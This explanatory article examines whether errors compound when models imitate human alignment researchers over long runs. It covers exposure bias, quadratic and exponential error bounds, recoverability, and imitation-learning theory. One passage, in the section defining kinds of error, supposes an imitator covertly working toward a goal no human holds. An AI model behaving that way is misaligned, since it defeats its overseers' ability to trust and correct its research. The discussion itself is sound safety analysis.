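# Compounding errors in AI imitations of human researchers over long runs

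## What is an imitated researcher, and why would its errors build up?

An imitated researcher is a machine-learning model that has learned to predict what a human researcher would write or do next, and acts on those predictions. Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, hope to give such models hard research problems, because software can run faster than a person and in many copies. The plan depends on the model staying close to the human over a very long run. The model works in small steps, each using the result of the last, so a slight deviation early on affects every later step. Researchers disagree about whether these deviations stay slight or build up until the model behaves in ways no human would.

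### From predicting text to imitating a person

The usual starting point is an autoregressive language model, which produces a sequence one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each conditioned on the tokens before it. In training, the model receives a stretch of human text and gives a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model to lower its log loss, the average negative log probability that it gave to what the human actually wrote. For a model q and human documents x of n tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write this loss as

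L(q) = −E[ (1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ].

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts the amount of training text for that model at more than 10 trillion tokens.

To run the trained model, an operator supplies an opening passage. Software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the passage, feeds the longer passage back in and repeats. Cao and Vempala point out that with unlimited computing power, this would amount to generating whole documents. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would produce each human document as often as humans do. Real models fall short where the next token is hard to compute. For example, a person can write "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" after picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model given that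 opening has to factor the product to continue. Research notes probably contain many sentences of this type. A researcher can write "The fault was in the data loader" in seconds, but may have spent an afternoon on a search that the notes leave out.

In robotics and control, the same procedure is called imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as copying an expert's way of choosing actions from demonstrations alone, without any reward signal, and counts text generation among its applications. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict each of the expert's recorded actions from the situation in which it occurred. Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning in which the human author is the expert, the text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. A model trained only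 in this way is an imitator. A trajectory is one complete run of actions and observations, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it.

Published papers would be incomplete demonstrations of research because they leave out most of the dead ends. One way to collect better demonstrations is to put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record their keystrokes. The keystrokes are the actions, and everything the group is shown between keystrokes is an observation. Engineers would train a model on this record, freeze its weights and run it.

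### The proposal, and the systems that exist

One simple-minded idea for alignment is to simulate a group of alignment researchers and let them solve the problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers this easily the best of such ideas. He argues that the simulated group should do no worse than the real researchers would have done, and may do better by running faster than real time. Human behaviour is also a simple target to train against, and about as well aligned as the humans themselves. But he warns that the ideal version simulates people in a stable setting for a long time, while most people imagine prompting a language model for something like an essay from the year 2050, which is far outside its training text.

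Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical foundations of agency, has considered a distilled copy of a human researcher running at ten times human speed. Distillation means training a model to reproduce another agent's recorded behaviour. Wyeth would find this path very promising if the copy were perfect and stayed faithful over a long run. Even then, Wyeth worries that it would be too slow, because the smartest models of the day could run at the same speed, and that imitation may be less safe than its supporters hope.

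No AI system in wide use is an imitator in the strict sense. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, whether or not a person would have behaved that way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment work, and Anthropic says it also uses reinforcement learning after the first stage of training its Claude models. Systems that already do alignment research are not copies of particular people either. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which search the literature and propose fixes for one alignment failure at a time, are built on the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.8. Measurements of such systems are therefore only indirect evidence about imitated researchers. Rewarding results may teach a model to correct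 its mistakes, but it may also make the model behave less like a human.

### How a misreading becomes a fact

Suppose a researcher has kept a working log for five years, and engineers train a model on it to imitate the researcher. On the first day of its run, the imitator compares a new training method with an old one. The old method scores 71.2 percent and the new one 70.8 percent, but the imitator mistakenly writes in the log that the new method helps by 0.4 points.

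The slip is small, and the researcher might have made it herself when tired. But on day two, the sentence is part of the input. In her real logs, a sentence like that almost always followed a result that supported it, and a plan to build on the result came next. So the most likely continuation is a larger experiment with the new method, then an explanation of why it works, then design choices that assume the explanation. By the second week, the original numbers are many thousands of tokens back, and dozens of entries contradict them. Each entry may be a fair prediction of what the researcher would write after such a log, but she would probably never have had such a log in front of her.

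Ordinary training does little to prepare the model for this. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) explains that even when the model predicts a token wrongly, its next input is the human's real token, so in training it never has to continue from its own mistakes. The paper also argues that training on expert text implicitly signals that all earlier steps are correct, so a model that drifts will keep reasoning from a flawed context until its logic collapses. The claim about the implicit signal fits the log well. The collapse is less certain, because real logs also contain misreadings that their authors caught a week later, and a model trained on enough such examples could learn to catch its own.

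Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias: in training the model sees only human words as context, and in use it sees words that it generated. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) turns the idea into a quantity, for a student model that learns from a teacher model:

exposure bias = (loss on contexts the student wrote) − (loss on contexts the teacher wrote).

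A value of zero would mean that the student matches the teacher as well after its own text as after the teacher's. When the teacher is a human researcher, the second term is easy to estimate from her recorded log. The first takes a lot of work to estimate, because somebody has to show her the student's log and ask what she would write next.

Exposure bias is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model met in training and those it meets in use. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. Ross and Bagnell (2010) observed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that an imitator breaks this assumption because its own actions affect what it sees later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) added in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that after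 a single mistake, the learner may face observations completely unlike any in the demonstrations. One of their test problems was steering a car in a racing game, where demonstrations by a driver who never leaves the road don't show how to get back onto it.

A good average score can therefore mislead, because the per-step error, ε, measures how far the imitator's next action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged only over situations that the demonstrator reaches. An imitator with a tiny ε can still behave very badly in other situations. Errors compound when early errors cause later ones, making the total error grow faster than in proportion to the horizon, T. Ross and Bagnell showed that in the worst case the total can grow with the square of T. Errors need not compound, however. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) describes output getting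 worse with length as a practical fact, but notes that in theory this should not happen when the set of models being searched contains one that behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

Some early evidence that the mismatch matters comes from very short texts. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to caption photographs, gradually replacing more of the human words in its input with the network's own. BLEU-4, a standard score for overlap with human captions, rose from 28.8 to 30.6. When they substituted random words instead, the score still rose to 29.2, so part of the gain may have had little to do with practice on the network's own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate a flaw in the method. If the human wrote "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the training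 target is still the human's fifth word, so the model learns to write "walk" twice. A research log has the same problem on a larger scale, because it records what the researcher wrote on day two after her own first day of work, but not what she would have written after the imitator's first day.

### What "error" can mean

Much of the disagreement about long runs comes from using one word for a detectable difference, a loss of quality and inhuman conduct.

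A detectable difference is anything that would let a statistician tell the imitator's text from the human's. Cao and Vempala formalize this with a distinguisher, a yes-or-no test that takes a context and the k tokens after it. The test's advantage is the gap between how often it returns yes for the model's continuation and for the human's, averaged over positions in human documents. If no test up to a given size has more than a small advantage, the model is indistinguishable from the human at that level. These contexts all come from human documents, so the guarantee does not directly cover day 200 of a log the imitator wrote alone. A detectable difference may also be trivial. If the imitator uses slightly more semicolons than the researcher does, a statistician with a year of entries would identify it with near certainty, even if the habit never got worse.

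Foster and colleagues measure loss of quality as regret, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's. They do not assume that the expert is optimal, so an imitator with zero regret is only as good as the expert it imitates. The misread result is a loss of this kind because it wastes weeks of work and produces a false conclusion, though the prose may look exactly like the researcher's.

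Inhuman conduct is behaviour that neither the demonstrator nor any other person would engage in, such as filling a hundred pages with one repeated paragraph or, more dangerously, working covertly towards a goal that no human holds. A false belief about a training method does not count, even if it lasts for years, because people hold such beliefs too. The claim that imitation is safe depends most on whether drift ever leads to inhuman conduct.

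The three are related, but unevenly. A check for inhuman conduct is a kind of distinguisher, so a model that passes every possible test also passes that one, within the allowed tolerance. A tolerance of one in a thousand would still allow a rare disaster. Passing the check for inhuman conduct, however, does not mean a model would pass every other test. This matters when reading experiments on drift. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) compares a student model's next-token predictions after its own text with its predictions after a teacher's text, using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The paper treats the gap as evidence that errors accumulate, and it reports that the teacher's predictions also diverge between the two kinds of text as the sequences lengthen. Some of this divergence would occur without any error, because two logs that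 the same researcher might have started on the same morning would also drift apart, and so would a perfect predictor's forecasts for them.

### The same person, given the same year

All three kinds of error should be judged by comparing the imitator with the same researcher, given the same time and inputs. Over several months she would learn, drop hypotheses and change her mind about which problems matter, so an imitator that still wrote day-one entries on day 200 would no longer be imitating her accurately. She would also make mistakes, so the misread result counts against the imitator only to the extent that the imitator misreads results more often than she does or takes longer to notice.

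"The same inputs" is a hard condition to meet. An imitator may work for the equivalent of two years with no colleagues, conferences or weekends, and a human researcher in that isolation might begin to behave oddly too. The researcher also wouldn't write the same log twice, so the imitator's log has to be compared with the whole range of logs she might have produced. Nobody can make that comparison in full, because she can live the year only once and an imitator running at ten times her speed finishes a year's work in about five weeks.

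## How quickly can small errors grow over a long run?

Calculating how much damage a given per-step error could do doesn't require a full comparison with the human. The damage depends mostly on how long the effects of a mistake last. If one wrong step ruins everything after it, the loss at first grows with the square of the run's length, and a long enough run is almost entirely wasted. If every mistake wears off after a few steps, the share of wasted work stays the same however long the run is.

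### The worst case

Suppose an imitator takes a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and that after its first wrong action it can never get back on track, so all later steps are worthless. The first error comes at step t if the imitator gets t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). That error wastes step t and everything after it, T − t + 1 steps in all. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, multiply these two quantities and add up the results for every step at which the first error could come:

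expected loss = Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), with t running from 1 to T.

While most runs are still free of errors, (1 − ε)^(t−1) stays close to 1, and the sum is roughly ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. The loss grows with the square of T because doubling the length of a run doubles both the chances of an error and, on average, the loss that follows one. Growth slows for longer runs, since the loss over T steps can't exceed T.

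The table shows the expected loss for ε = 0.0001, or one wrong step in 10,000. The last column is for an imitator whose errors each spoil only ten steps.

| Steps in the run | Steps lost if errors are permanent | Steps lost if each error lasts 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 48 (4.8%) | about 1 (0.1%) |
| 10,000 | about 3,700 (37%) | about 10 (0.1%) |
| 100,000 | about 90,000 (90%) | about 100 (0.1%) |

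If each token is a step, a log that grows by 400 tokens a day reaches 100,000 steps in 250 working days. When errors are permanent, the percentage loss depends almost entirely on εT, the error rate per step times the number of steps, so an imitator that errs a tenth as often can run ten times as long with the same percentage loss.

Ross and Bagnell proved a more general limit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run, then

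J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + εT²,

where ε is the per-step error on the demonstrator's own runs. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, gives a short proof. At any step, the imitator has either matched the demonstrator so far or departed from her earlier. If it has matched her, it is in a situation that she also reaches, so the measured error rates apply. If it has departed, the proof assumes the worst and charges the full cost of 1. The chance of having departed is at most the sum of the error rates at all earlier steps, and the error rates of all T steps add up to εT. So the extra cost is at most εT at each step, and at most εT² over the whole run.

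The proof does not require errors to be independent or evenly spread. The limit is about twice the earlier sum because the errors could all fall on the first step, where they waste the most. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, which no researcher does. But Rajaraman and colleagues show that the limit also holds for a demonstrator whose choices vary, if ε is the total variation distance between her choices and the imitator's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

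### Examples that reach the limit

Ross and Bagnell also built a small example in which the loss is exactly εT². Sokolov's version has three situations. The demonstrator starts in situation 0 and chooses action A, which takes her to situation 1. There she chooses action B at every step until the end. A wrong choice at the start would take her to situation 2, where the right action is A, but she never goes there.

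The imitator chooses A at the start with probability 1 − εT and chooses B everywhere else, so it is always right in situation 1 and always wrong in situation 2. On the demonstrator's own runs, it errs with probability εT at the first of the T steps and never at the others, so its average error rate is ε. When it runs alone, it takes the wrong turn with probability εT and then gets all T steps wrong, so its expected loss is εT².

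With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, one run in ten fails at the first step, and the average loss is 100 steps. With T = 10,000, every run fails at the first step, yet the imitator still agrees with the demonstrator on 99.99 percent of her steps. A research project may have decisions like this too, such as the choice of question, which might take up one line in a log of thousands. A model could choose a bad question every time with almost no effect on its average score.

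Sokolov works through another example, by Kääriäinen, in which errors persist but can be undone by luck. A model labels each item in a sequence 0 or 1, and all the correct labels are the same. The model repeats its previous label with probability 1 − ε and switches with probability ε. After one switch, every label is wrong until another switch happens to put things right. The expected number of wrong labels is

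T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

For ε = 0.0001 this comes to about 47 in 1,000, 2,800 in 10,000 and 47,500 in 100,000. At first the errors build up almost as fast as they would if they were permanent. The error rate then levels off at half, because a model that has lost track of the right label still gets it right half the time by chance. A false belief copied from each log entry to the next would behave similarly, but research questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the model would be right by chance less often.

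These examples show how much loss a given error rate allows, but not that training would produce an imitator that loses that much. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in the three-situation example, a single demonstration shows the right first move, so behaviour cloning copies it and loses nothing. But they also prove that for any learning method, with S possible situations and N demonstrations, there is some problem on which the expected loss is at least proportional to ST²/N, and so grows quadratically with T. This happens because the learner has nothing to copy in situations the demonstrations never covered. Avoiding this growth requires further assumptions, such as those Foster and colleagues use to prove that it disappears.

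### Errors that wear off

In the last column of the table, each error spoils the step where it occurs and the next nine, and then the imitator recovers. The loss is about 0.1 percent at every run length. In general, if an error lasts k steps, the expected loss is about εkT, which grows only in proportion to the horizon. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, therefore advises reading the T in the quadratic limit as the length of time one mistake can spread, not as the number of decisions in the run.

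The technical name for this property is recoverability, the degree to which a single wrong action can be made good afterwards. Foster and colleagues define it by asking how much reward one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards:

μ = the largest value, over all situations x and actions a, of Q(x, demonstrator's action) − Q(x, a).

Here Q(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation x and letting the demonstrator do the rest. μ is small if she could repair any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a mistake can ruin the whole run even when she takes over. Ross and colleagues proved that the imitator's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most μεT, provided ε is the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into.

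That condition is hard to meet, because μ describes what the human could repair, and the imitator may not know how. Errors wear off only if the task is forgiving and the imitator has learned how to recover. In the racing game, a human driver near the edge of the road steers back. Bagnell reports that a model trained only on demonstrations fell off the track three or four times per lap, and that no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. Even a simple linear model could predict the driver's steering well, and its error on demonstrations kept out of training was close to its error on the training data, so the usual checks did not reveal the problem.

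Research mistakes last for very different lengths of time. A misspelled variable name usually causes a crash within minutes. A misread result may stand for weeks, and nobody can undo the deletion of the only copy of the raw data. Even if only a small share of errors are permanent, they soon waste more steps than all the others combined. Take ε = 0.0001 again, and suppose that one error in 100 is permanent while the rest last ten steps. Over 100,000 steps, the permanent errors waste about 4,800 steps and the temporary ones about 100. Over a million steps, the permanent errors waste 37 percent of the run, while the temporary ones still waste only 0.1 percent. For a long project, the overall error rate matters much less than the rate of errors that nobody repairs.

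### The argument that long answers must fail

A simpler calculation has made the same worry famous among people who work on language models. Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n,

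which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun, at the time a leading AI researcher at Meta, concluded that autoregressive language models are doomed and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, converts the formula into a half-life, the length at which half of all answers are still correct. It is about 70 tokens for an error rate of 1 percent and about 700 for 0.1 percent.

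The formula gives the chance that no error has happened yet, which is also the basis of the worst-case sum above. But it counts an entire answer as wrong if it contains a single error. If ε = 0.0001 and each error lasts ten steps, an imitator has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 100,000 steps without an error, even though 99.9 percent of its steps are good. This strict standard may be the right one for a mathematical proof, but a research log is still good if it contains a mistake that is soon corrected.

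The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. LeCun stated this assumption in his slides for a September 2025 seminar, according to the trade publication PPC Land, and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun had earlier called it a strong assumption in an interview. If it is false, long runs could do better or worse than calculated. Suppose that nine runs in ten contain no errors and the tenth has an error rate of 0.001 per step. The average rate is still 0.0001, but the chance of a clean run of 100,000 steps rises from 0.005 percent to 90 percent. However, one error may also make others more likely. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "accuracy cliff" on repetitive tasks, where errors accumulated faster than independent ones would. The drop typically came at lengths between about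 10 and 300, far too short for the models to have run out of context.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the error rate is not the same for every token. They separate a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. If k of the n tokens are key, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

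where e_non approaches zero as context accumulates. Everything then depends on how fast k grows. Suppose that e_key is 1 percent and that the other tokens are always right. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the chance of no error is about 91 percent if k grows like the logarithm of n, and 37 percent if it grows like the square root. If k is a fixed 9 percent of n, the chance is about one in 8,000.

The evidence for this model is weaker than its algebra. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but if that percentage is fixed, the decline is still exponential, only slower. They hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, partly because they think even a book-length argument needs only a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. A researcher's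 log is also a difficult case for the hypothesis, because each experiment adds facts to get right, so the number of important decisions probably grows roughly in proportion to the log's length.

Their follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), partly concedes this. It re-examines the best-known results showing a steep decline and finds that accuracy fell mainly with the number of facts or the size of the problem, not with the number of tokens as such. But it accepts that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. It also reports that the same kinds of failure recur, with two types of error making up 86 percent of failures across 14 models on one set of programming problems. Developers can remove many such errors with a tool, for example by letting the model run its own code, which counts against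 the claim that only a redesign would help. This works best on familiar tasks in a narrow setting. The paper proves that no finite list of fixes can cover an open-ended domain that keeps producing new kinds of failure, and research is probably such a domain.

The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. But models often write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and correct it, so the chance that the final answer is wrong can fall as the text gets longer. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* considers this enough to refute the argument. Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a two-state model, in which a system has a chance ε of going off track at each step and, once off track, a chance r of recovering. In the long run, the system is off track for a share ε/(ε + r) of the time. With ε = 0.0001, that is 0.1 percent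 if r is 0.1 and about 9 percent if r is 0.001. If r is zero, the system eventually goes off track and stays there. Miranda proposes testing which model better fits systems whose output goes through a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, but reports no results yet.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion blames pure imitation for compounding errors, rather than generating text one token at a time. They argue that a model could stay coherent for a long time if its training data contained plenty of its own mistakes followed by corrections, but that this would take a dataset many times larger than the internet. The post's author replies that a model may only need to learn to correct small deviations before they grow. This dispute applies directly to imitations of researchers, because they can learn how to recover from mistakes only from human examples.

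LeCun's argument fails as a general law. It implies that at least half of all 10,000-token answers would be wrong unless e were below 0.00007, but Arbuzov and colleagues note that models already write many coherent pages and routinely correct themselves along the way. However, they also write that the text following a mistake at a key token agrees with the mistake, which makes the output fluent but wrong. The misread result in the researcher's log is an error of this kind. The exponential formula still describes the chance of avoiding such errors if they occur at a steady rate and nobody catches them.

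### Counting the difference in nats

It is also possible to measure how far an imitator's text departs from the researcher's without deciding which tokens are errors. KL divergence is convenient for this because it adds up. If p is the researcher's distribution over texts and q the imitator's, the divergence over n tokens is the sum of the divergences at each one:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ E[ D( p(next token | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ‖ q(next token | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ) ],

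where the average is over contexts that the researcher wrote. An imitator that differs from her by 0.001 nats per token therefore differs by 2 nats over 2,000 tokens.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this total into an upper limit of √(D/2) on the total variation distance between the two distributions. For whole texts, this distance is the largest gap between the researcher's and the imitator's probabilities of producing text of any particular kind. At 0.001 nats per token, the limit is 0.1 after 20 tokens, 0.5 after 500 and 1 after 2,000. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so from that point on the inequality no longer rules out anything, even an imitator that always does something the researcher never does. Sharper inequalities keep the limit just below 1, but this makes little practical difference on a long run.

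In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter uses a related calculation to defend LeCun's conclusion. As the text gets longer, a typical text by the model becomes exponentially less probable, under the human distribution, than a typical human text of the same length. The model therefore moves further from its training data. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* accepts the mathematics but answers that this kind of ratio shrinks for almost any two processes that differ at all. Users care whether each step makes sense, and an imitator of one person could lead a different life from hers and still think like a human.

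The example of the imitator that overuses semicolons supports the author's reply. If one in 100 tokens in the researcher's log is a semicolon, and the imitator uses semicolons 1.5 times as often, this difference alone produces a divergence of about 0.001 nats per token, even though the imitator's research is just as good.

A much worse imitator can have the same total divergence. Suppose it matches the researcher exactly, except that at one token in 1,000, on average, it writes something she never would. Its divergence is also 0.001 nats per token, but about 86 percent of its logs contain at least one such departure within 2,000 tokens. The reverse divergence, D(q‖p), would distinguish the two cases, because it is still about 0.001 nats per token for the semicolons but infinite for the departures. However, training on log loss reduces only D(p‖q), where p is the human's distribution and q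 is the imitator's.

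## Can a good enough imitator avoid the build-up?

Errors need not build up if the models that training can choose from include one that behaves exactly like the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues proved that ordinary training on log loss then produces an imitator that loses less reward as the number of demonstrations rises, and that does not lose a larger share of the reward on longer runs. Statisticians call such a set of models well-specified. A set without an exact match is misspecified, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that the error can then grow with the length of the run.

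### Counting runs instead of steps

The simplest version of the argument assumes a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a list of M candidate models, one of which matches her exactly. Training keeps a candidate that agrees with her at every step of N recorded runs. Suppose a bad candidate would depart from her at least once in a share p of all runs. It has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one demonstration unnoticed, and a chance of (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN), of getting through all of them. There are fewer than M bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most M·e^(−pN). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives

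p = log(M/δ) / N.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model departs from the demonstrator in at most this share of runs. The horizon, T, does not appear in the formula. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the share is about 1.8 percent, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

A departure can reduce a run's total reward by at most R, the largest total possible, so the expected loss is at most R·p. A departure is equally likely in the human's runs, which supply the demonstrations, and in the imitator's, where the loss occurs, because the two behave identically up to the first departure. The bound holds however badly the imitator behaves afterwards, because the calculation already counts the full R as lost.

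This fits with Ross and Bagnell's three-situation example. The imitator that failed at the first step in one run in ten had a tiny average error, but its chance of matching 1,000 demonstrations is 0.9^1000, practically zero. Their quadratic limit still holds for a given ε. Training on complete runs makes ε small and also limits the chance of a departure anywhere in the run.

Real training rarely reaches perfect agreement, and this is where log loss helps. Added up over a run, the log losses equal minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence of actions. Minimizing the sum therefore selects the model that makes the recorded runs, each taken as a whole, most probable. Foster and colleagues measure the result with the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over runs, this is

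D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

where the sum covers every possible run. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no runs in common. In the well-specified case, D² between the demonstrator and the imitator is at most 2 log(M/δ)/N, again with probability at least 1 − δ. If the demonstrator is predictable, the expected loss is at most 4R times D².

A training loss that only counts wrong steps is more fragile than log loss, because stopping slightly short of the minimum can bring back a factor of T. Under log loss, the guarantee weakens only by the amount of the shortfall. But that shortfall is summed over the whole run, so a tiny shortfall at each token can add up and make the guarantee worthless. Longer runs therefore still need more precise training.

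The guarantee also requires that log M not grow with T. It stays constant if the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If every step has its own parameters, log M grows in proportion to T. The lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues, which grows with T², comes from this second case, because their demonstrator may follow a different rule at each step.

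The table gives the loss in the main cases that Foster and colleagues work out, leaving out constants and minor factors. L is log M, except in the second row, where it is the logarithm of the number of options at a single step. In the last row, μ is the most that one action can raise or lower the expected reward if the demonstrator carries on afterwards.

| Demonstrator and model | Whole run scored from 0 to 1 | Each step scored from 0 to 1 |
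|---|---|---|
| Predictable, shared parameters | L/N | T·L/N |
| Predictable, separate parameters for each step | T·L/N | T²·L/N |
| Random, shared parameters, worst case | √(L/N) | T·√(L/N) |
| Random, shared parameters, limited effect of each action | – | μ·√(T·L/N) + T·L/N |

The middle column applies to a project that either succeeds or fails, and the right column applies to work that has some value every day. In the first row, the number of wasted days grows with T, but the percentage stays the same, as it does for errors that wear off.

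### A demonstrator who varies

A human researcher belongs in the lower half of the table. Counting departures is useless for her, because two logs she writes herself will differ within a few words. The Hellinger distance still works, but it gives some differences more weight than others. If in 1 percent of its runs an imitator does something she would never do, the squared distance is about 0.01. If she chooses between two projects by tossing a coin and the imitator picks the first one 55 percent of the time, the squared distance is only about 0.0025, even though the probabilities are off by five percentage points.

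Even when the squared distance is small, the imitator can therefore differ fairly widely from the demonstrator in how often it makes each choice. This is why the loss for a random demonstrator falls only with the square root of N. Ignoring constants, limiting the loss to 1 percent of the reward takes about 100·L demonstrations from a predictable demonstrator and 10,000·L from a random one. Foster and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid the slower rate in general.

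The penalty depends on how much her random choices matter. The theorem measures this with a variance σ², which adds up, over all the steps of a run, the squared change in expected reward that each choice brings about. The loss is then roughly

√(σ²·L/N) + R·L/N.

If she varies only her wording, σ² is close to zero and the faster rate returns, but σ² is large if she sometimes picks a promising question and sometimes a hopeless one. When each choice has a limited effect, good and bad luck average out over a long run, so the percentage loss due to randomness falls as T grows.

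### Tests on games and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate other neural networks, the experts. The tasks included Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks to the right, and the Atari game BeamRider, in which the player shoots down enemies. Each imitator started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so it was always possible for it to match the expert exactly. The researchers made the experts predictable by always taking their average or most likely action, scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at 1, and varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps.

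In Walker2d, the loss hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider it fell slightly, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same skills. With 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each in Walker2d, log loss on held-out demonstrations predicted fairly well how well the imitator would walk. When the researchers trained with squared error instead, the held-out error predicted this less well, and some imitators with about the same error earned quite different rewards.

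The test on text was less encouraging. A small transformer learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing each one in the right order, and a second transformer learned to imitate it. A completion earned 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the loss rose as the number of brackets to write increased. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since longer strings need a more complex expert. As evidence, they report that a rough measure of the expert's complexity, based on the size of its weights, also rose with the number of brackets. In a simple driving game, both the loss and the complexity measure rose only slightly as runs got longer.

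This explanation is plausible, but it limits what the theorem can guarantee for research. Walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50, but a two-year project probably involves decisions that never come up in a two-week one. The number of models needed to include the expert may therefore grow with the length of the task, and the loss could grow with it without contradicting the theorem.

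Foster and colleagues conclude that the build-up of errors seen in practice in language models probably comes from difficulties with architecture, data or optimization rather than a basic limit of next-token prediction. If they are right, LeCun's call for a complete redesign goes too far, though better training could still be very hard.

### When no model matches the human

A set of models may lack an exact match for the human because, for example, the network is too small, or its input includes only the last part of a log that the human remembers in full. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* analyzes the case where the best available model is only close to the human. Let γ be the squared Hellinger distance between them over whole runs. However much data is used, next-token prediction with log loss can miss this model and return one whose squared distance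 from the human grows like γT, where T is the run length, until it is about as large as possible.

An example adapted from the paper shows how this happens. Imagine that a researcher's project logs are all 1,000 tokens long, and that training has to choose between two models:

- Model A matches her perfectly, except on one project in 10,000 that falls in a rare field. There it gives each token that she writes a probability of only 1/10.
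- Model B handles the rare field perfectly. But on a common type of project, which makes up 23 percent of the total, it gives her first token a probability of 4/5 and so gets off to a wrong start one time in five.

Model A spoils one project in 10,000 and model B spoils about 460, yet B has the lower log loss. In the rare field, A's loss is log 10, or 2.3 nats, on each of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.23 nats per project. B's loss is log(5/4), or 0.22 nats, once in each common project, for an average of 0.05. Log loss counts every token of A's failure, even though that failure spoils only one project. If the logs were twice as long, A's loss would double while it still spoiled just one project in 10,000, and training could select an alternative even worse than B.

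The growth is limited if no model in the set ever gives an action less than 1/W of the probability that the human gives it. The squared distance is then at most about γT·log W, plus a term that shrinks with more data, though this limit is looser if it has to hold with high confidence. If no such W exists, log loss can do arbitrarily badly. One remedy is to mix some of the demonstrator's probabilities into the model's during training. This is possible when the demonstrator is another language model, but a human cannot report the probability of each word she writes.

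Foster and colleagues found that if the best model is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, the error guarantee again doesn't depend on the length of the run, even though the model is misspecified. This divergence becomes enormous when a model assigns almost no probability to something the human does, so model A would not qualify. But the divergence is measured over whole runs, where small differences multiply. If it is 0.001 at every token, it reaches about 6.4 over 2,000 tokens, which is far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

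*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that changing the training loss cannot always prevent the build-up if the method still adds up separate losses for each token. For any such method, there are problems on which the squared distance is at least proportional to γT. This is only weak evidence against other losses, because the proof covers models with separate parameters for each step, unlike transformers, and uses a γ of 2^(−T). At 100 steps, even 100 times that number is too small to matter. The case against log loss is stronger, because examples like the one with models A and B work with a much larger γ.

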